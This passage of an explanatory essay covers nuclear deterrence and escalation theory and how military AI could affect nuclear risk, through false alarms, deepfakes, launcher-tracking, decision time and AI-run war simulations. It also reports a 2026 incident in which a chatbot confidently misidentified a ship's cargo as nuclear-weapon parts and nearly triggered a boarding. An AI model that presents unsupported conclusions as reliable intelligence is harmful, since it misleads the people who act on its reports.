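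The theory suggests that a leader might use nuclear weapons when defeat already seems almost as bad as retaliation, as it could to one who expects to be killed either way. But the 1992 estimates come from a very different setting, in which 25 graduate students chose between sums of money.

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The framing of a risky choice strongly affected the politicians' answers, and they were more inclined than ordinary citizens to persist with a failing course they had already invested in. This makes it harder to argue that experience in office corrects these tendencies, but the politicians were answering hypothetical questions, not deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon.

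Starcke and Brand (2016) combined the results of many experiments and found that people under stress took more risks and made worse decisions. Researchers typically create that stress by having volunteers give a speech or hold a hand in icy water. A president who has slept badly for a month and has ten minutes to respond to a missile warning is under far more strain, but he also has advisers and rehearsed procedures, and we don't know which difference matters more.

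Robert Jervis, whose work on the nuclear revolution supports the case for deterrence, also wrote one of the main studies of how leaders misread each other. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) draws on psychology and diplomatic history to show that decision-makers tend to fit new information into what they already believe and to see the other side as more united and calculating than it is. If a crew's mistake sends a missile across a border, the government on the other side may assume that someone at the top ordered it. Such errors change the leader's estimates of r, s_n and s_c, so he can reason correctly and still make a disastrous decision.

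Psychic numbing, Slovic's partial explanation for the survey answers about Iran, could weaken another restraint, the reluctance to kill civilians. In an earlier experiment, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people valued a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. A leader who thinks about enemy civilians in this way may feel little more reluctance to kill a million than to kill a hundred thousand.

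Numbing reduces the fear of retaliation much less. In the earlier example, the political damage alone came to 20, as much as the expected gain, so using nuclear weapons would have brought no net gain even if the leader felt nothing about his own country's dead. Waltz replies to psychological arguments in general that the possible loss is too large and obvious to overlook. This is convincing for a leader who understands that he is choosing between peace and nuclear war, but less so for one who has misread what the enemy is doing.

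### Threats that leave something to chance

A leader could also cause a nuclear war that he would never have chosen to start. Brinkmanship means putting pressure on an opponent by raising a shared risk of nuclear war that neither side fully controls. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why this might work when an opponent would not believe an outright threat of nuclear war. He compared the problem to an argument between two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, he is more persuasive, because it may capsize even if he doesn't want it to.

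In a war, a government can raise the risk of nuclear use by putting its nuclear forces on alert, moving warheads out of storage or giving local commanders more freedom to act. Each step makes an accident, an unauthorised launch or a misreading by the enemy more likely.

A leader in such a crisis can yield or stand firm. Let W be the value to him of winning, Y the value of yielding, D the value of disaster and p the chance that standing firm ends in disaster. In the simplest case, the opponent gives way if there is no disaster. Standing firm is then better than yielding if:

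(1 − p) × W + p × D > Y

Rearranging gives:

p < (W − Y) / (W − D)

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest chance of disaster at which it still makes sense to stand firm. It is the leader's gain from winning instead of yielding, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 10, yielding −10 and disaster −190, the critical risk is 20/200, or 10 per cent. If the leader would also lose office by yielding, so that Y falls to −90, the critical risk rises to 50 per cent. A leader with a personal reason to fear defeat is therefore more dangerous in such a contest.

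Two leaders who each set a 10 per cent limit on risk can still exceed it together. If each takes a step that carries an 8 per cent risk and considers only his own moves, both think they are within the limit, but the combined risk is about 15 per cent.

The risk also builds up over time. Suppose each round of the crisis carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. A leader who has come through five rounds cannot undo the risk he has already run, so he only has to decide whether to go through one more. With the same values for W, Y and D, another round is worth it if he thinks the chance of his opponent giving way in that round is just under 20 per cent or higher, even if he plans to yield straight afterwards. Both leaders can believe this about each other round after round. The total chance of disaster is 18 per cent after ten rounds and slightly over half after thirty-five, though neither leader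 accepted more than a 2 per cent risk in any one round.

Fear of a surprise attack can make such a crisis worse. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined the idea that one side might attack because it feared the other would attack out of fear. He asked whether the two fears could multiply even between rational players who understood their predicament.

How sure a leader must be of an enemy attack before striking first depends on how much striking first would reduce his losses. If an enemy's first strike would cause a loss of 1,000 units and attacking first would reduce that only to 900, he should wait unless he is at least 90 per cent sure that the enemy is about to strike. If attacking first would reduce the loss to 100, he needs to be only 10 per cent sure. Second-strike capability keeps both sides closer to the first case, because neither can reduce its losses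 much by going first.

Deterrence theorists can use the same formula to argue for optimism. Nuclear war could be far worse than −190, and if D is −1,990 the critical risk falls to 1 per cent, so sensible leaders should back down early. They can also argue that the growing danger persuades one side to yield. But nobody can measure p during a crisis, or tell a 1 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one. If earlier alerts ended safely, a leader may conclude that they were never very dangerous. The threat also works only if the danger is real. If governments ran a 1 per cent risk in each of fifty separate crises, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40 per cent.

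### Conventional strikes that threaten nuclear forces

Governments can raise the nuclear risk inadvertently as well as through deliberate brinkmanship. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the American political scientist Barry Posen described how NATO's plans for a conventional war with the Soviet Union could have done so. NATO's air forces expected to attack Soviet air defences, and the US Navy expected to hunt Soviet submarines in northern waters. But the air defences also protected nuclear forces, and some of the submarines carried missiles that Moscow needed for retaliation. A successful conventional campaign could therefore have looked like the start of an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union.

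In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, which is mainly about how AI might add to the problem, Johnson (2021) identifies three causes of inadvertent escalation in Posen's account. One is the security dilemma, in which a state makes others less safe by trying to make itself safer. Another is the fog of war, the confusion that makes it hard to know what has happened and why. The last is a military doctrine that favours attack, because it sends forces deep into enemy territory, where the nuclear weapons are.

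These causes reinforce each other. States value their nuclear forces so highly that they may see a weapon meant for conventional defence as a threat to those forces. If a government responds with threats or alerts, the other side may take this as unprovoked aggression. Both sides have less time to correct the mistake once fighting has started. The American strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Johnson points out that states can skip rungs, and that two opponents may disagree about which rung they are on.

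Caitlin Talmadge applied Posen's argument to a war between the United States and China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). American forces would probably attack Chinese missile bases, command networks and submarines to protect Taiwan and their own ships. Some of these serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The DF-26 missile, for instance, can carry either kind of warhead. Talmadge thought such a campaign was unlikely to destroy China's whole nuclear arsenal. But as the arsenal shrank, Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States meant to destroy the rest, and see limited nuclear use as their least bad option.

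China had fewer than 300 warheads when Talmadge wrote, and now has more than twice as many. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy, so its leaders should have less reason to panic over the loss of a few launchers. But it doesn't solve the problem of command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton, in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), warned that a state might attack satellites or communications for conventional reasons without realising that its opponent also used them for nuclear operations. The United States, for example, uses its early-warning satellites to track both conventional and nuclear missiles. An enemy that blinded them to help its conventional missiles get through would also make it harder for Washington to detect a nuclear attack.

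A defender of deterrence would answer that "use them or lose them" justifies firing only if using the weapons leaves the state better off than losing them. Using a few wouldn't save the rest, and would give a more powerful opponent a strong reason to destroy them. A state in this position would do better to disperse its mobile missiles, send submarines to sea and tell the attacker which targets to avoid.

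This reply is a strong argument against the idea that a threatened government would automatically launch. But dispersing missiles can itself look like preparation for an attack, and a warning about forbidden targets reveals where the nuclear forces are. The attacker may also be unable to avoid those targets if it cannot tell the two kinds of missile apart. The reply is most convincing when the defender has enough survivable weapons to wait and both governments can still communicate.

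### Plans to use nuclear weapons first

Some governments prepare to use nuclear weapons early in a war because they expect to be weaker in conventional fighting. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), Vipin Narang called this posture asymmetric escalation and contrasted it with assured retaliation, in which a state keeps its nuclear weapons to respond to a nuclear attack. France adopted asymmetric escalation during the Cold War, and Pakistan did so later. Narang found that it deterred conventional attacks better than the other postures he studied. But the threat is believable only if the weapons can be ready quickly, so the government may have to move them towards the front and loosen its control over them during a crisis.

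Pakistan's short-range weapons show how this might work. Indian officers developed a plan called Cold Start to seize small areas of Pakistan quickly after a major terrorist attack, before outside powers could intervene. A threat to destroy Indian cities would do little to deter such a small attack. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, which it could use against the advancing troops instead. Pakistan hopes that r in the inequality would be lower for a small strike on soldiers than for an attack on a city, and that India will stay out because it knows this.

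India says that it would respond to any nuclear attack, including one on its forces abroad, with massive retaliation. If Pakistan believes this, it would expect that firing a single Nasr could lead to its own destruction. But it may think it could fire one without provoking that response if it doubts that India would destroy whole cities over the loss of some tanks. The military gain is also doubtful, for the reason Powell's staff found in 1991, and Pakistan would probably detonate the weapons on its own territory. The Nasr therefore makes more sense as a signal to stop than as a way to defeat the invading force.

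Western governments suspect that Russia has a similar plan. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines "escalate to de-escalate" as using a tactical nuclear weapon for battlefield gains and then de-escalating. It adds that Putin may instead be trying to make his adversary concede by threatening nuclear use without carrying it out. Evidence that Russia makes nuclear threats to force concessions therefore doesn't show that it intends to use nuclear weapons.

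The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's official statement of nuclear policy, claimed that Moscow believed nuclear threats or limited first use could end a conflict on terms favourable to Russia. Supporters of this reading cite articles Russian officers wrote in the late 1990s, when Russia's conventional forces were weak, and exercises that ended in simulated nuclear strikes. Olga Oliker argued in *Russia's Nuclear Doctrine* (2016) that there was little evidence that Russia had lowered its threshold for nuclear use. Russia's published doctrine at the time reserved nuclear weapons for responding to the use of weapons of mass destruction or to conventional attacks that threatened the existence of the state.

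Kofman, Fink and Edmonds (2020) found in *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management* that Russian military writers discuss limited nuclear use to contain or end a war, but mostly at a late stage, after threats and conventional strikes have failed. In November 2024, Russia loosened the wording of its nuclear doctrine to cover conventional attacks that pose a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The change could widen the circumstances in which Russia would use nuclear weapons, or it could be another threat aimed at Western governments that were arming Ukraine.

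Critics of limited first use think that a leader who tried it would be relying on the enemy to show restraint just after a nuclear weapon had killed its soldiers. The enemy could instead respond with a small nuclear weapon of its own and hope that the first side would stop. USIP points to the limited military gains from tactical weapons, and says that Washington's private warnings of "catastrophic" consequences suggested that a nuclear strike by Putin would be almost suicidal. That is a good reason not to strike, provided that Putin believes the warnings and thinks he would survive without striking.

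A state that plans to use nuclear weapons only late in a war could still reach that point sooner than it intended. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked Russian military papers, written between 2008 and 2014, that listed possible conditions for nuclear use. One was the destruction of a fifth of Russia's ballistic-missile submarines. If that condition still applies, an enemy navy could meet it with conventional torpedoes, without knowing how many submarines Moscow was prepared to lose.

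## How AI in military command could raise or lower the risk

AI may help navies find submarines faster, which could lead them to cross an opponent's nuclear threshold sooner. This is one of several ways AI could affect a decision about nuclear use. Each changes the chance of success with or without a nuclear weapon (s_n and s_c in the inequality), the chance of nuclear retaliation (r), or the time available to think. Sometimes AI would change the real figure, and sometimes only what the leader believes it to be, but he has to act on that belief.

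Most writing on the subject is pessimistic. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes an internet search that found several hundred works published since 2022, mostly negative about AI in nuclear weapons systems. The count excludes articles by or about the US military, which might have been more favourable.

Specialists also disagree about how much AI nuclear forces use. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argued that if militaries used AI properly, it could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and helping nuclear forces survive an attack. Scharre and Depp (2026) said in an interview that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in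 Nuclear Operations* (2026) says that nuclear-armed states are "rapidly integrating AI" into their nuclear operations. Both could be right if AI use is growing quickly from a low level.

Outsiders have little evidence to settle the matter. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But the requests were public, and China would probably not advertise its most secret projects.

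If nuclear forces use little AI, AI would affect the risk of nuclear war mainly through its use in the conventional war, which is what most concerns SIPRI. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that experts worry decisions about nuclear targets and escalation are becoming harder to separate from conventional ones.

### Time to decide

AI has already made conventional war faster. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that the US-Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in the same way without AI. A government under attack at that pace must either respond quickly or take several more strikes while it deliberates. SIPRI warns that the pressure to act quickly could spread to the people who decide whether to use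 nuclear weapons and lead them to misjudge the enemy.

AI could also help missiles arrive with less warning. Boost-glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. They fly little faster than ordinary long-range missiles but get closer before the defender detects them. An AI Frontiers essay estimates that they cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This may overstate the loss for the United States, because its satellites should still detect the heat of the rocket that launches the weapon. But radar would detect the weapon later than an ordinary missile, so the president might spend most of the decision time waiting for radar to confirm the satellite warning.

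Extra time matters because the first ideas in a crisis are often bad. AI Frontiers notes that many of the most dangerous options the US government considered during the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first few days, and that officials later dropped them.

War on the Rocks (2022) argues that AI could give commanders a much better picture of events and more time to make informed decisions. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the staff need 12 to assess the warning and the launch order takes 5 to carry out. The leader then has 13 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to 4 minutes, he has 21. But he gains those 8 minutes only if the military lets him use them. It could instead plan to launch earlier, or the enemy could use its own software to attack sooner.

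How long leaders have to decide also depends on policy. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning, before the enemy's missiles land. SIPRI notes that France does not have this posture, and that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. China and India would therefore take longer to launch, which leaves less scope for a hasty mistake.

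Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects very short deadlines to give military planners a stronger incentive to rely on AI. Time pressure would then also make software errors more dangerous.

### False alarms

Early warning is the most promising use of AI in nuclear command because it mostly involves matching physical signals to known patterns. Agahi describes software that could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier ones. AI could also look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. Both uses could help prevent false alarms, which technical failures have caused several times.

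Reducing false alarms also makes each remaining alarm more believable. Suppose that a year of crisis carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a real attack, which the warning system would certainly detect, and that the system gives a false alarm about once every ten years. An alarm then has about a 1 per cent chance of being real (0.001 out of 0.101). If AI removed 95 per cent of the false alarms, that chance would rise to about 17 per cent (0.001 out of 0.006).

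Whether this makes war less likely depends on how sure the leader must be before he fires. In the earlier example based on Schelling's reasoning, a leader who could barely reduce his losses by firing first had to be 90 per cent sure of an attack, so he would wait with either the old alarms or the new ones. A leader with vulnerable forces had to be only 10 per cent sure. He would have ignored the old alarms but would act on the new ones, even though five in six were still false. His chance of starting a war by mistake would rise from almost nothing to about one in 200 a year.

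No real leader follows such a rule exactly, and a real leader would have other evidence to consider. A much better system would also solve most of the problem. If AI removed 99.9 per cent of the false alarms, about nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real, and the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to one in 10,000 a year. The danger comes from a system that is good enough for a leader to trust but whose alarms are still usually false.

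Depp and Scharre suggest a safeguard modelled on the rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. Two AI systems with different algorithms, trained on different data, would check each other. If each mistook 1 per cent of harmless events for attacks and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only one harmless event in 10,000. If a fifth of the events that fooled one system also fooled the other, this would happen 20 times as often. Independent errors could be hard to achieve, because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train either system on.

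The wording of an alert matters too. Depp and Scharre imagine software trained to detect the fuelling of a missile. An alert that reads "fueling" may lead an analyst to look for more evidence, whereas "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion about the enemy's intentions that the image doesn't support.

### Confident mistakes about the enemy

AI can contribute to a war simply by being wrong. Slovic and Lin make this claim in the title of their October 2026 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, "AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war". Thorne makes a similar argument in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* and describes an incident that CNN uncovered.

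In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US special operations analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the claim in the usual format for intelligence reports. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". The US military had sent up aircraft and was preparing a boarding party when an official checked the report and discovered the mistake.

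That source may have exaggerated, and a clash over one ship would have been far from nuclear use. But an AI output did change what one nuclear-armed state was about to do to another's vessel. The report's format also made an unchecked claim look more reliable.

People make such mistakes without AI. In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles, but neither gap existed. AI adds speed and volume. CNN's sources said that similar errors were not uncommon in US intelligence, and that pressure to produce reports faster was making them more likely. Practice may help, since *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that AI's effect on nuclear stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience of it.

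SIPRI considers AI better at puzzles, which more data can solve, than at mysteries such as an enemy's intentions or resolve. If software mistook a bluff for preparations to attack, it could change the leader's estimate of r or of how soon the enemy will strike.

Leaders also have more information than they can weigh. Johnson argues that the volume of classified and public material in a modern crisis makes them more likely to fall back on mental shortcuts. AI could help by condensing this material, but leaders would then depend on the software to keep what matters. If a summary omits the one report that contradicts the rest, they may not know there is anything to question.

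### Forged information

An enemy, or a third party that wants two states to fight, could also fabricate evidence. Johnson gives the example of false reports that missiles have left their bases or that a nuclear weapon has exploded. In 2018 people in Hawaii received a mistaken phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and he suggests that North Korea could spread similar alerts on purpose.

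AI makes it easier to produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), Dumbacher warns that a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy was about to strike first. One that circulated in 2022 appeared to show Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms, and another in 2023 appeared to show Vladimir Putin announcing full mobilisation.

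A fake video doesn't produce an infrared signal or a radar track, so it is unlikely to pass the checks on a missile warning. It could more easily persuade a government to mobilise troops or put its forces on alert. The other side would then detect real military activity and might respond with an alert of its own. By that stage, exposing the forgery might not end the crisis.

Forgeries can also affect leaders through the public. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in 2019, Johnson writes, false stories and doctored images spread during a heated Indian election campaign and fed demands for retaliation against Pakistan. In the brinkmanship formula, public anger lowers Y, the value of yielding, so the leader will accept a higher risk of disaster before backing down. The case also shows that propagandists can stir up this anger with fairly simple fakes, so it is hard to say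 how much AI adds.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

AI that helps locate second-strike forces is a less direct threat than a false alarm, but it could do more damage to deterrence. Mobile missiles and submarines survive because the enemy can't find them all. RAND researcher Edward Geist warned in a 2018 World Economic Forum article that software able to combine drone video, satellite data and social media posts might convince a state that it could lose its ability to retaliate.

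Suppose a state has 30 mobile nuclear launchers, and each has a 20 per cent chance of surviving an enemy's first strike, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are destroyed is about one in 800. If AI cut each launcher's chance of survival to 2 per cent, the chance of losing them all would rise to 55 per cent. With the same 2 per cent chance per launcher, a state with 300 launchers would have about a one-in-400 chance of losing them all. This fits SIPRI's assessment that large and varied arsenals should remain fairly secure in the near term, while smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable.

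Even against the small arsenal, the attacker would face a 45 per cent chance that at least one launcher survived. If retaliation caused a loss of 1,000, as in the earlier examples, the expected loss would be 450, far more than the 100 a complete victory is worth, so a sensible attacker would hold back. But a defender who thinks he has a 55 per cent chance of being disarmed may not trust the enemy to be sensible, and may feel he has to use his weapons before he loses them.

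AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation even if it doesn't work. Johnson argues that inadvertent escalation depends less on whether an attack on nuclear forces would be effective than on whether the opponent believes it would be. He finds that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures.

Companies could add to such fears by advertising their software. The Chinese firm MizarVision says it can track the transport of US medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific "in real time", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Another Chinese firm claimed that for AI "there is no absolute 'stealth'", but the Daily Herald reports that US officials and former analysts doubted that Chinese firms could defeat American stealth technology. A government that knows less about its own vulnerability might find such claims harder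 to dismiss.

The war with Iran offers a non-nuclear example of the pressure to fire. AI Frontiers describes Iranian crews trying to launch hidden missiles and drones before American drones found and destroyed them. Firing a conventional missile early makes sense because it is worth little once the enemy has found it. Firing a nuclear weapon, however, could bring about the destruction it was meant to prevent.

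States can respond by hiding their weapons better or building more of them. SIPRI thinks that fear of increasingly autonomous American conventional forces is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. A bigger arsenal would make the loss of each launcher less alarming, but it could also prompt rivals to build more. AI could also help defenders, and Depp and Scharre list stronger second-strike forces among its benefits. Johnson, quoted by Jacobs, says AI may strengthen deterrence by making threats look more credible, which would raise the attacker's estimate of r.

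AI may also change the conventional military balance. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* suggests that autonomous weapons could make weaker countries more tempted to use nuclear weapons. In the inequality, the enemy's better weapons lower s_c for the weaker side, so a nuclear strike has more to add. For the stronger side, s_c rises, so it has less reason to use nuclear weapons. If AI also helps an enemy find and kill leaders, a losing leader may have to count his own life among the stakes, which raises V. Iran had no nuclear weapons when Khamenei was killed, so we can learn little from his death about how a nuclear-armed leader would react.

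### Using AI to explore how a war might escalate

Some analysts think that not using AI would be the greater mistake. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay by Leo Keay for the London defence institute RUSI, argues that AI is mainly valuable for helping people think about how a war might unfold. Keay gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times. In these simulations, nuclear use tended to occur when one side faced conventional defeat in the region, before its survival as a state was in danger.

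Keay reached similar conclusions through exercises with human players and his own analysis. This gives the result some support, but the methods were not fully independent because the model had already processed lessons from wargames. Planners could still use the model to look for dangerous situations they had missed.

*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) goes further, arguing that AI should estimate how an enemy would respond to particular attacks. Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. In his example, the United States is considering a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan. A model might estimate a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per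 cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input, and humans would make the decision.

Peters made up the percentages to illustrate the idea, but they also show the difficulty of relying on such estimates. Together they give a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear response. If the United States valued destroying the base at 60 and a nuclear response at minus 1,000, the attack would make sense only if that chance were below 6 per cent. The model's estimate would therefore rule out the attack. An estimate of 4 per cent from another model would justify it, and nobody could easily tell which was right. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days when she gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, but there is no such record for nuclear war.

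Keay himself wants AI to map possible routes to escalation, with the drawbacks and risks of each, and does not think it should be judged on prediction. This use is more modest and avoids treating the percentages as measurements. But if a busy commander asks which route is most likely, the AI could end up being used for prediction anyway.

Zatsepina points out that governments keep much of the history of nuclear crises secret, so a model could learn from an incomplete record without its users knowing what was missing. She also argues that AI's stabilising uses depend on conditions that states seldom meet, such as transparent algorithms, shared rules and mutual trust. This is a serious problem for a system that two rivals would have to trust, but less so for software that a state uses to check its own sensors. Human planners work from the same incomplete history, as Keay's argument implies,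 so a fair test would compare AI with their judgement.

Political leaders may never look at such a model. AI Frontiers argues that they are too confident in themselves to hand over a nuclear decision or follow a machine against their own judgement. But according to New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, it is highly likely that AI will increasingly support leaders making these decisions. A leader might also receive the model's conclusions through staff without knowing that they came from a model, much as the officials who planned to board the Chinese ship received an ordinary-looking report.

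### Striking launchers that carry both kinds of warhead

Several of these mechanisms operate at once when a conventional attack hits equipment that also serves nuclear forces. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The New Republic describes "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable missiles before they take off, as a neglected danger. A state that suspects such interference can't be sure its weapons will work.

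Such an attack doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use. SIPRI notes that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond to any of these attacks with nuclear weapons, even after November 2024, when it added drones to the kinds of air attack its nuclear doctrine covers. But the strikes left most of Russia's arsenal untouched, and a state with fewer weapons might react differently.

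Suppose state A is fighting state B, which has 40 mobile missile launchers. Ten carry nuclear warheads and 30 carry conventional ones, but the two kinds look the same from the air. B is firing its conventional missiles at A's airbases, so A tries to destroy the launchers. A's AI software combines satellite images, drone video and radio signals to find them, but cannot identify which type of warhead each one carries. The table compares this search with a slower one without AI, assuming that A hits launchers at random.

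| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed each night | 4 | 12 |
| Average number of nuclear launchers lost on the first night | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher on the first night | 70% | 98% |
| Nights until all 40 are gone | 10 | Just over 3 |

AI adds risk here even though it makes no mistakes. A hasn't tried to attack B's nuclear forces, but it is almost certain to do so. B's leader learns in the morning that he has lost three of his ten nuclear launchers. If the losses continue at that rate, he will have four left after the second night and one after the third. Each night he becomes less confident that he could retaliate, and he has days instead of more than a week to find out what A intends.

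B now moves its remaining launchers out of their bases to protect them, and A's software detects the movement. If the alert describes vehicles leaving a base, A's commander may wait for more evidence. If it describes preparations for a nuclear launch, he may decide to destroy the launchers at once. An immediate strike would then confirm B's fear that A wants to disarm it.

AI could also lower some of the risk. It might recognise B's nuclear units by their guards, support vehicles or communications, and A could then order its forces to avoid them. But A could use the same information to target B's nuclear launchers in a disarming strike, so B would have reason to fear the software whatever A intended.

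On B's side, software could check whether A seems to be targeting nuclear launchers deliberately. Three of the 12 launchers destroyed were nuclear, which is the number expected if A struck at random. If A had destroyed eight or more of B's ten nuclear launchers, chance would be a very poor explanation, since a random attack would do that only about once in 4,400 tries. However, the software can't predict what A will do the next night, and B's leader might not believe a reassuring calculation while the strikes continued.

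People could stop the process at several points. A's leader could forbid attacks near known nuclear bases before the campaign, though B might then fire conventional missiles from those areas. A's targeting officers could remove doubtful launchers from the list, if they had time to check a dozen a night and their information was correct. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that a US missile hit a school in Minab, in a building that was once part of a military base, and that American intelligence maps had not shown the change. AI's part in that strike was unclear, but a careful officer working from an equally outdated map could approve a strike on a nuclear unit.

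A's leader could also pause the strikes after the first night and contact B. This would give B's conventional launchers time to escape, but it would be the clearest evidence that A did not intend to disarm B. SIPRI recommends military hotlines, checks against several sources and more than one layer of human approval before any nuclear use. B's leader could use all three before deciding whether to fire. He would have more time than a president facing a missile warning, but with fewer nuclear launchers left each morning, he might think it too dangerous to wait.

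## What leaders did in past and present wars

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a war since 1945, even in wars that nuclear-armed states lost, such as the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. We would expect this record if deterrence works. The opposing case is only that some leaders would order a nuclear strike in some circumstances, so it also predicts restraint in most wars. To test the two cases, we have to look at how close particular leaders came to ordering a strike and what stopped them.

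### Kargil, 1999

In May 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, India discovered that Pakistani soldiers posing as militants had crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries. They had occupied mountain posts near the town of Kargil, above the main road to Indian garrisons further north. India took more than two months to drive them out, and around a thousand soldiers died, possibly many more.

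At the end of May, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon" in its arsenal to defend its territory. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton, later wrote in *American Diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2002) that the United States had disturbing evidence that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for possible deployment. Clinton met Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, on 4 July and asked whether he knew that his military was preparing nuclear missiles. By Riedel's account, Sharif seemed taken aback and said only that India was probably doing the same. The Indian journalist Raj Chengappa reported in *Weapons of Peace* (2000) that India had readied some of its weapons.

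Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army during the war, denied Riedel's claim. In his memoir *In the Line of Fire* (2006), he wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999 and called talk of preparing nuclear strikes "preposterous". He had reason to play down the danger, since many people blamed him for the operation. Riedel's version, in turn, makes Clinton's diplomacy look more important. Neither India nor Pakistan has published records that would settle the matter.

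India's air force had orders not to cross the Line of Control, although bombing the supply bases behind it would have helped the Indian soldiers attacking uphill. This fits Waltz's view that nuclear-armed states fight for limited aims. But staying on its own side also won India the support of the United States, and India recovered most of the posts anyway. General V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, has said the army was ready to cross the line if it needed to. Diplomacy and success on the ground may therefore explain India's restraint just as well as fear of nuclear war does.

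Pakistan's decision to start the operation fits the stability-instability paradox. In 1965 India responded to Pakistani infiltration of Kashmir by invading Pakistan itself, and the planners of the 1999 operation seem to have assumed that nuclear weapons would prevent a repeat. However, Pakistani officers had proposed similar operations years before the 1998 nuclear tests, so nuclear weapons probably made an old plan look safer.

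Sharif had the incentive to gamble that Goemans describes, but he agreed to withdraw. He warned Clinton that his enemies at home would move against him if he withdrew with nothing to show for it. He also brought his wife and children to Washington, which Riedel took as a possible sign that he was afraid he could not go home. The army overthrew him that October, and he went to prison and then into exile. One explanation for his decision to withdraw is that the generals who could punish him also had physical control of the weapons, so he could not have used a nuclear strike to save himself from them.

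### Ukraine, autumn 2022

Russia came much closer to a serious military defeat. In September 2022, Ukraine broke through Russian lines near Kharkiv, in the north-east, while its forces in the south closed in on Russian troops around the city of Kherson, who had the Dnipro river behind them. On 21 September Putin ordered a mobilisation and said that Russia would use all the weapons it had to protect its territory, adding that this was "not a bluff". Nine days later he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. The Kherson region was one of them, so his threat now formally covered land that his army was in danger of losing.

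Adam Entous's *The Partnership*, published in the *New York Times* in March 2025, reports that US intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 per cent if Russian lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Their earlier estimate was 5 to 10 per cent. The new one came after they overheard Russia's commander in Ukraine, General Sergei Surovikin, talking about using tactical nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian forces from crossing the Dnipro and heading for Crimea. Bob Woodward's *War* (2024) also gives the 50 per cent figure and describes American fears about what Putin would do if Ukraine surrounded around 30,000 Russian soldiers in Kherson.

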